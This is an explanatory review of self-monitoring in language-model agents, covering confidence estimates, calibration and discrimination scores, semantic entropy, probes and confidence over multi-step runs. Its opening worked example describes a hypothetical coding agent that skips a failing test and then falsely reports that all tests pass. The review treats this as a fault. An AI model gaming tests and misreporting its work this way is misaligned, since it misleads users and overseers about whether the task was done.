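# How language-model agents monitor themselves: confidence estimates, loop detection and checks of persona against behaviour

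## What self-monitoring means for an agent and how it is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. A run can go on for a long time with nobody watching, and an early mistake can spoil much later steps. Self-monitoring means keeping track of how a run is going. Its main forms are estimating how likely the agent is to succeed, noticing that it keeps repeating actions that achieve nothing, and checking whether the character it claims to have matches what it does. These signals can come from the agent's own statements or from programs or second models that monitor it, and how far a signal can be trusted depends a good deal on its source.

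### A bug fix, step by step

An agent combines a model with a harness, an ordinary program that runs the commands the model issues, returns the results, keeps the history and can stop the run. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains how the company's coding agent works, describes this cycle of action and observation as the core of every AI agent. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, which OpenAI treats as the signal that the agent has finished. Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the next step, from simpler "workflows", in which code written in advance does. The term "agent loop" can be confusing because engineers also say that an agent is in a loop when it is stuck, which is the kind of loop that needs detecting.

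Suppose a subscription program crashes whenever it renews a contract signed on 29 February 2024, because it adds one to the year and 29 February 2025 does not exist. A company gives the bug to a coding agent, whose instructions describe it as a careful engineer who never alters a test to make it pass. In step 1 the agent searches the code for the renewal function, and the harness returns a file name. In step 2 it opens the file. In step 3 it changes the function so that the contract renews on 28 February. In step 4 it runs the tests, and one fails because the company's rule is to renew such contracts on 1 March. In steps 5, 6 and 7 it reruns the tests without changing anything and gets the same error each time. In step 8 it opens the failing test and marks it to be skipped. In step 9 it runs the tests again and sees no failures. It then tells the user that it has fixed the bug and that all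 tests pass.

The trajectory of such a run is the full record of its task, actions and observations. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed. The bug fix has nine action-observation pairs, in which a monitor could have detected three different things.

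One is the chance of success. The agent could have been asked for a probability before step 1, after the failed test in step 4, or at the end, and an honest estimate would have fallen over that time. Another is repetition. In steps 4 to 7 the agent ran the same command and got the same result, which gave it no new information. The last is whether the agent's behaviour fits its persona, which is the character, traits and values that a model is told to have or says it has. The instructions described a careful engineer, and that is hard to reconcile with step 8.

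Any of these can easily go wrong without the others. An agent can rerun a command five times and still fix the bug, fail without repeating itself, or get the right result by means its persona rules out. But here the break with persona also makes the confidence estimate less reliable. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that an agent should get "ground truth" from its environment at every step, such as a command's output, to assess its progress. The failing test would have provided this, and by skipping it the agent broke with its persona and removed the best evidence about its chance of success. A probability based on the clean result in step 9 would therefore be far too high.

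### Judging a run and changing its course

Psychologists have long distinguished monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is changing course because of that judgement. In 1979, the developmental psychologist John Flavell described how each influences the other. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, rewrite his model as an algorithm for language models. In the model, a person senses that a task is difficult and picks a strategy to suit. They then get a sense of how well it went, which prompts them to check whether the answer is plausible, is coherent or leads towards the goal. They revise what they know about their own abilities and use that knowledge in the next round.

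Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, sharpened the distinction by splitting thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is information flowing up from the object level, and control is information flowing down to it. Control can start, continue or end an action, but it brings back no information, so it depends on monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, and Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism "spylike". An agent that puts its chances of success at 20% after the third identical error, then runs the same command a fourth time, is monitoring without control. A fixed step limit is nearly the reverse, because it ends the run at step 50, say, however well or badly the run is going.

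Poor monitoring leads to poor control. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students had to study each item on a list until they were sure of recalling it with 100% accuracy. They later recalled 49%. Each item got only one study session, so the result is little evidence of how people learn over weeks, but the students stopped studying because they felt sure, and that feeling was a bad guide. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a possible reason. Information that comes to mind easily is often remembered correctly, but in hurried reasoning the same ease creates an illusion of being right. A coding agent's closing message resembles the students' decision to stop studying, because it ends the run whether or not its claim is true.

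It also matters when a judgement is made. Nelson and Narens separate predictions about future performance from confidence in an answer already given. They divide the predictions into how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one can't currently recall. In people, these kinds of prediction correlate only weakly, so an agent that makes a good estimate before it starts may not make a good one halfway through.

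Most AI research of this sort has dealt with monitoring, and Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, finds very little on control. He also warns against judging a monitor in isolation. In one system for turning word problems into equations, fewer than half of the alarms pointed to a real error (a precision of 0.488), but the system still solved 87.7% of the problems because it called in a stronger model after an alarm. A mediocre monitor can be good enough where a false alarm does little harm. Conversely, Shakarian cites a theoretical result that even a very accurate error detector may fail to improve a classifier, since knowing that a label is wrong doesn't supply the right one.

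Researchers often call all this "metacognition", but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some papers use the word for a model rereading and revising its output, and others for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) propose that for AI systems it should mean a working capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, without implying conscious introspection or subjective awareness. That sense is enough to describe the evidence on agents. Liu and colleagues also report a more sceptical view, that language models have no real cognition to monitor and merely reproduce the patterns of self-assessment in their training text.

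The measurements don't depend on settling that dispute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that psychology defines monitoring operationally, by the statistical correspondence between what people report about their performance and how they perform. Anyone can compute the same correspondence for a model. The paper cautions that shortcuts can produce it too. A model that gives low confidence to every long question will look self-aware on any test where the long questions happen to be hard.

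### Who is doing the monitoring

A self-monitor is a signal that the acting model produces about itself. If the user asks the agent after step 9 how likely its fix is to be correct, its answer of "85%" is a self-monitor. An outside monitor is a rule, a classifier or a second model that watches the agent. One example is a harness that compares each command and its result with the previous ones and halts the run after the third identical failure. This harness would have stopped the bug fix at step 6.

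A second copy of the same model counts as an outside judge, though the literature doesn't always make this obvious. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked whether agents can predict their own success, and called the estimated probability P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". In their experiments, one instance of a model wrote a software patch. Another instance of the same model, with different instructions, received the task and the patch and estimated the probability that the patch was right. It could read the code but not run the tests. This second instance was judging work it had not done, so the "I" in P(IS) is used loosely.

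The difference matters because the two kinds of monitor use different information. An agent reporting on itself has the whole history of the run in its input, including dead ends that never reached the final patch and every misunderstanding that went into it. If it mistook 28 February for the renewal date in step 3, it may well repeat the mistake when asked for a probability. Its answer also becomes part of the history it reads at the next step, so asking can change the run. The rule that counts identical failures is cruder. It works just as well when the agent reports that it is making progress, but it catches only the problems its programmer anticipated.

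Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as readings from an imperfect instrument. Their model is the specialist in optics, who examines a telescope to find out where its image is valid and where it distorts, unlike early astronomers, who took what they saw through it as a true picture. An agent's stated confidence of 85% should also be treated as a reading from an imperfect instrument.

### Scoring a probability

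Scoring an agent's confidence estimates requires a set of runs, a stated probability of success for each, and a reliable verdict on each, for instance from tests that the agent could not see or alter. Here c is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Researchers score self-monitoring on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the runs it rates at 70% succeed. Discrimination, which psychologists studying metacognition call sensitivity, is how well the agent's scores rank successes above failures, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Researchers mostly measure these two properties with three numbers.

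- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by stated probability. In each bin one takes the gap between the average probability and the actual success rate, then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of runs in it. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all runs. Lower is better.
- AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

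For example, an agent might give each of ten runs a 0.8 probability of success when three succeed. All ten runs fall into one bin, where the average probability is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.3, so the ECE is 0.5. Each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.46. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure are tied.

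If the agent instead says 0.3 every time, the gap disappears and the ECE is 0. The Brier score falls to (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all 21 pairs are still ties. This agent is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its estimates don't help identify which runs will fail, so someone with time to check only four of the ten patches might as well pick them at random.

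A third agent shows the opposite fault. It says 0.9 for each of the three successes and 0.8 for each of the seven failures.

| What the agent says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 every time | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for successes, 0.8 for failures | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1 |

Its ECE is the worst in the table, and it is by far the most useful of the three: accept everything above 0.85, send the rest to a human, and no mistake gets through. (The 0.59 assumes that 0.8 and 0.9 fall into separate bins. Put them in one bin and the ECE drops to 0.53 with no change in the agent, which is one reason to be wary of comparing ECE figures across papers.)

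The Brier score combines both properties, and Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to separate them. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The agent that always says 0.8 has a penalty of 0.25 and no credit, so it scores 0.46. The agent that always says 0.3 has no penalty and no credit, so it scores 0.21. The third has a penalty of 0.451 and gets the full credit of 0.21, so it scores 0.451. In this example, an agent that knows only its average success rate scores 0.21, so a score that looks respectable doesn't show that an agent can tell its successes from its failures.

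Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. With a record of past runs, a program can learn that "0.9" from this agent means nearly certain success and "0.8" nearly certain failure, and relabel the numbers. Relabelling can't help an agent that reports the same confidence for every run. Kaddour and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. Second instances of the model estimated, on average, a 73% chance that its patches were correct, but only 35% were, and the ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which passes the stated probabilities through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the ECE to 0.01. Because the curve always rises, it didn't change the order of the runs, and the AUROC for that order was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70). The rescaled probabilities were therefore right on average but still close to useless for picking out the bad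 patches.

Even AUROC can overrate or underrate a monitor, because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart on some tasks than on others. Psychologists correct for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′, which Liu and colleagues describe. Here d′ measures skill at the task, and meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information that went into the answers, and a ratio below 1 means that it uses only some of it. The method usually needs a restricted answer format, such as a choice between two options, so it suits quizzes better than bug fixes.

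These scores can also serve as training targets, in which case the choice of score affects what confidence an agent learns to state. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a run succeeds with probability p and the agent states c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at c = p. The absolute difference between c and the outcome y is not a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is 0.3, an agent averages 0.42 by stating 0.3 and 0.30 by stating 0. Lower is better, so this score rewards exaggeration. ECE has a different flaw, since an agent can reach zero by always stating its average success rate.

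Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a higher numerical reward. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, it does not encourage the model to state accurate probabilities. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or another model, prefer. Lin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that such training on human feedback can make a model's stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

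All of these metrics are harder to interpret for agents. Lin and colleagues point out that ECE and the Brier score need a verdict for every prediction, which is often unavailable halfway through a run. Step 3 of the bug fix, for example, stopped the crash but set the wrong date, so it is unclear whether it counts as a success. AUROC can be misleading because run length varies widely. If long runs mostly fail, a monitor that only counts steps will rank runs quite well without assessing the work. Small samples also inflate ECE. An agent with a true success rate of 30% that always reports 0.3 confidence is perfectly calibrated, but in a batch of ten runs its ECE is exactly 0 only if three succeed, which happens about 27% of the time.

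## How confidence is read from a single answer

Most methods for estimating a language model's confidence were developed for a single question and answer. Agents use the same methods, but Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that good calibration at every step does not guarantee it over the whole run.

The failed test in the bug fix depended on when a one-year contract signed on 29 February 2024 renews. Suppose a model is asked this directly and answers "28 February 2025", when the right answer under the company's rule is 1 March 2025. One can find out how confident the model is by looking up the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, asking it to state its confidence as a number, asking it whether the answer is true, repeating the question several times, or examining its internal activations.

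### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, an answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of about 0.32.

Every extra token makes the product smaller, so long answers look doubtful even when the model was fairly sure of each word. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms over the L tokens of the answer:

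(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here the average log-probability is −0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.75 per token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that averaging treats long answers as no more uncertain than short ones, though sometimes they are.

The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway, but some commercial providers don't release them. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 5,000 trivia questions the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, which is high enough to be useful. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest average, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four, gained the least, from 62.7% to 80.1%. For every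 model the signal was weakest on science and technology.

The main weakness of token probabilities is that they measure how predictable the wording is. Even when a model assigns a high probability to one date, that probability can be split between "28 February" and "the last day of February", so each phrase gets a lower one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by giving their models lettered options, so that each possible answer was a single token. In that format their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Agents rarely answer by choosing a lettered option, and in free text a typical probability of 0.75 per token does not mean a 75% chance of being right, so someone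 has to work out the conversion from past answers.

### Stated confidence

A simpler method is to ask the model for a number, which uses a few extra tokens and works with any model. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer a question and then give an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and topics that invite common misconceptions.

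Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible confidence values, and its three most common values accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. Both were overconfident at their most common value, which is consistent with the general pattern described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). However, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models were underconfident on a coaching task.

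Dai and Wang then changed the scale to see whether the models would adapt. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 76.8% of the time, although only 15 of the 74 available values are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21.2% of the numbers from Qwen3-30B fell clearly outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers clustered towards the top. Dai and Wang suspect that these numbers come partly from patterns in how numbers appear in training text, and only partly from any assessment of the answer.

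Crowding also produces ties, which limit how well stated confidence can rank answers. Gemini's figures suggest that this limit could be severe. Gemini got 78% of all questions right and 79% of those on which it stated 100, so a stated 100 carried almost no information. If all the questions were pooled, Gemini's AUROC could be no higher than about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79, which raises a doubt about the study. They average each figure over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The finding about crowding is more reliable because the counts of stated values don't depend on the AUROC.

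### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a method that questions the model about its own answer and reads the token probabilities of the reply. The model first answers the original question. A program then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model gives to "True". Using only two labels avoids the problem of wording, and because the probability can take any value, the scores don't crowd together as stated numbers do. The method requires one more short query and access to token probabilities.

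They tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and code. It separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. But a model tends to find its own answers more plausible than it should. Including solved examples in the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question before asking about one also improved its judgement. In the contract example, a model that had "1 March 2025" among its alternatives would have some reason to doubt "28 February 2025".

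The same paper introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which can be estimated without generating an answer. Kadavath and colleagues obtained it from a small added output layer rather than by asking the model in words. They trained this layer, on questions with checkable answers, to predict how often the model's sampled answers would be right. If three in ten answers to a question are right, the correct P(IK) for that question is 0.3. Training requires many sampled and marked answers, but scoring a new question then takes only one pass through the model. An agent could use this score to decide whether to look something up before answering.

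A P(IK) layer trained only on trivia still predicted, to a useful degree, which mathematics, story and coding questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant document or a good hint, so adding the company's renewal rule to the prompt should raise it for the contract question. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that such a layer may partly learn which questions are hard for any model. Whether confidence reflects special access to a model's own states is a separate question.

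### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. Sampling agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one in meaning. Suppose the model answers the contract question ten times, wording each answer differently. Seven answers mean 28 February 2025, two mean 1 March 2025 and one means 29 February 2028, so the agreement is 0.7. Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as sampling one.

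Deciding which sampled answers match is easy for numbers and lettered options but hard for sentences, so Kuhn and colleagues devised semantic entropy. A program samples the answers and passes them in pairs to a smaller language model, which judges whether each answer implies the other. If both do, the program groups them together. The smaller model also sees the question, because "the last day of February" and "28 February" mean the same thing only if the question is about a non-leap year. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand, these judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

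The program then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For groups of seven, two and one, this gives

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the program had treated the ten wordings as ten meanings, each would have had a share of 0.1 and the entropy would have been ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. The model would have looked completely lost when it in fact had a clear favourite. Entropy also picks up something that agreement misses. If the three minority answers had all meant the same date, the entropy would have been 0.61, and if they had meant three different dates it would have been 0.94. Agreement is 0.7 in both cases.

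Counting answers is a simplification that works without token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues instead add up the model's probabilities for answers with the same meaning. In their example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count separately and 0.33 if the first two count as one meaning.

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Ten answers form at most 45 pairs, and the program can skip many of them by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. On trivia questions, with a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted correctness better than P(True) or ordinary entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic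 entropy*. According to a summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the method detected errors better than token-level measures on both short and long answers, and a system could raise its accuracy by answering only when the entropy was low.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only some hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They target "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model with no basis for choosing a renewal date might give a different one each time, and the entropy would be high. But if its training has led it to treat 28 February as the anniversary of 29 February, it may give that date in all ten answers. Agreement would then be 1 and the entropy 0, even though the answer breaks the company's rule.

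Taking more samples wouldn't help. A thousand samples give a more precise estimate than ten of how the model distributes its answers, but they add no new evidence about the contract. They all come from the same model and prompt, so a false belief or a missing fact affects every one of them. Liu and colleagues cite research that found high-certainty hallucinations across a range of models and tasks, and *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly points out that explanations can be statistically confident and still invalid. Catching such an error requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the company's own test. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, if a question has several right answers.

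The cost of repeated sampling matters more for reasoning models, because they write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 17 tasks. They used three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. They also tested an equally weighted average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives the average AUROC.

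| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

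A score combining agreement and stated confidence did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. One likely reason is that agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence can break those ties. Agreement did worse than stated confidence on average, but on law questions with eight samples it scored 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. The tasks had short, checkable answers, mostly multiple choice. Deciding which answers match would be much harder for software patches.

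### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its next token. A researcher builds one by having the model answer many questions, saving the activations at a chosen point, such as the last token of each answer, and marking each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) layer works on a similar principle.

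Once trained, a probe takes little extra computation to run, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But building one requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, so it is an option for developers and people running open models, but not for ordinary customers of a commercial service. Researchers have tried several inputs, including the final token's activations and the model's attention scores, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that improved decisions about when a model should use a tool. They note that this improvement came from an external intervention, not from the model's own judgement. In that sense a probe is an outside monitor, even though it uses data from inside the model.

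The main weakness of a trained probe is transfer to new tasks. Kuhn and colleagues object that such predictors need answers marked right or wrong for the task in question and seem unreliable on questions unlike their training data, citing Kadavath and colleagues' own results as part of their evidence. A probe trained on trivia may have learned which trivia topics the model finds hard, which would be little use for judging a change to a renewal function.

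### The effect of preference training

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. These models at first appeared miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This adjustment divides the model's internal scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For example, a temperature of 2 changes a 0.95 to 0.05 split between two options into 0.81 to 0.19. The preferred option stays the same and only the strength of the preference changes. The result suggests that preference training had distorted the scale of the probabilities on those tests but preserved much of the information in them.

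That result concerns token probabilities. This temperature adjustment doesn't directly correct a number that the model writes in text, and Lin and colleagues report the damage from preference training in stated confidence.

Cacioli's data allow a more recent comparison, between the base version of Llama-3-8B and its "instruct" version, which was trained further as an assistant. On trivia, the AUROC of token probabilities was similar for the two, at 0.847 for the base version and 0.833 for the instruct version. Cacioli also measured how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a fraction of that uncertainty. From the base version to the instruct version, this fraction fell from 0.256 to 0.140 in science and technology but rose from 0.269 to 0.350 in sport. This is a single pair of models, and the extra training covered more than preferences,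 but the results are a reason not to assume that preference training does the same damage everywhere.

### Confidence relative to skill

The ratio meta-d′/d′, or M-ratio, is meant to correct for AUROC's dependence on task difficulty.

Suppose a model must decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory behind the measure, signal detection theory, assumes that each review gives the model an amount of evidence, which is usually higher for positive reviews, and that the model answers "positive" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. Positive and negative reviews form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. One can calculate it from the answers:

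d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If the model answers "positive" for 84% of the positive reviews and 16% of the negative ones, the two positions are about +1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

An ideal judge would be more confident the further the evidence lay from the cut-off, so its d′ determines how well its confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge would have produced the model's confidence ratings. If the ratings in this example are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the ratings don't reflect some of the information behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information after it answers but before it rates its confidence.

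*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 sentences per model and task, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so no model's confidence ratings used all the information available for its answers.

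For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed significantly from task to task, but the M-ratio did not. The changes in AUROC closely followed d′, which suggests that they reflected task difficulty rather than how well the models judged themselves. When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. To find a case where the measures gave opposite rankings, they had to compare one model on one task with another model on a different task. AUROC on the relevant task is the more direct guide for deciding which of an agent's answers to check. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out whether a model could judge itself better with the information it already has.

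Cacioli's revised paper of July 2026 no longer supports the finding that AUROC and the M-ratio rank a set of models in exactly opposite orders, though Liu and colleagues cite Cacioli for it. Trivia questions with free-text answers do not offer a choice between two options, so the earlier analysis had to derive both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. This forces their ratio close to 1 however good or bad the model's confidence is. The revised paper replaces the M-ratio with the fraction of uncertainty removed, which ranks the four models exactly as AUROC does.

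Cacioli also found that the scoring program often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, but the model fell from first to third place for how informative its confidence was. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program still rejected were right.

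Cacioli's objection to the ratio seems to apply to Dai and Wang as well, since they also calculate d′ from the confidence scores. Still, their M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92, rank the six models in the same order as AUROC does. Their finding that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100 does not depend on the ratio alone, because meta-d′ also rose for every model they tested, though only from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2.

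## How confidence is estimated over a whole task

The methods described so far score one answer to one question. An agent's run contains many actions, and the user mostly wants to know whether the task will succeed. Scoring every action and combining the scores has problems, and so does scoring only the agent's closing message.

Each action in a run depends on earlier ones, because the agent reads its own earlier outputs before choosing the next one. In the bug fix, the agent settled on 28 February in step 3 and took that date for granted afterwards, so it could have been confident about every later action and still failed. Tools also add errors, such as an out-of-date search result, and Lin and colleagues point out that a model can't estimate those by examining itself.

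Sampling is also harder to interpret for a whole task than for a single answer. Ten answers to a question about a date should agree, but ten runs of a coding agent may open different files in a different order and all end in a correct fix, so disagreement between actions doesn't always mean doubt about the result. Judging whether two actions are equivalent is harder than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it depends on what the actions do in that task.

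A score for the closing message also comes too late to prevent mistakes during the task. An agent can recover from opening the wrong file, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated product

Multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for a whole run, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose task has two steps, both decided by the same fair coin.

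Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, and a single coin flip decides the outcome of both. The agent gives each step a 50% chance, so multiplying its estimates gives 1/4 for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the true probability is 1/2. If step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the task never succeeds. The agent's 50% estimates are perfectly calibrated in both cases, because each step succeeds half the time.

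What the product leaves out is the correlation between the steps. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For two steps of 0.9 that are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.81. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and the result is 0.855.

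Correlation between steps makes little difference when there are only two. If each has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is between 0.8 and 0.9 whatever the correlation. Over twenty such steps, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12, but the true chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. With more than two steps, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to calculate that chance.

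An agent's errors at different steps are probably positively correlated, since an early mistake makes later ones more likely, and Lin and colleagues found this in some real runs. When errors are positively correlated, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. So if a product of stated confidences is far too high, positive correlation can't explain it, and the step confidences themselves are the first thing to check.

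The chance that every step succeeds always equals the chance that step 1 succeeds, times the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on to the last step. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the second factor is 0.95, and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. During a run, an earlier failure may be invisible, as when a wrong date causes no error message. Estimating them from past runs requires runs with no earlier failure, which become scarce at later steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when no earlier step has failed, only about 38 runs in 100 reach step 20 without a failure.

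All of this assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, but an agent can sometimes recover by retrying a command or changing its plan. In the bug fix, the agent could still have corrected the date after the failed test. Suppose both steps of a task succeed together in 81% of runs, and the agent repairs half of the other runs. It then completes the task with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.905, which is higher than the success rate of either step.

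Lin and colleagues consider avoiding this problem by counting a step as a success if the task can still be completed after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do. But nobody can observe that label during the run, and estimating it amounts to estimating the run's chance of success, which was the original problem.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Some methods combine uncertainty scores without treating them as probabilities to multiply. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, average the uncertainty of all the steps, giving more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have lost its way:

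U = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Here N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i and Wᵢ is its weight. The uncertainty is calculated from the average log-probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action at that step. Because of the squaring, one very uncertain step counts for more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, three steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 have an ordinary average of 0.4. The formula gives 0.49 if all the weights are 1, and 0.94 if the weight of the last step is 2.

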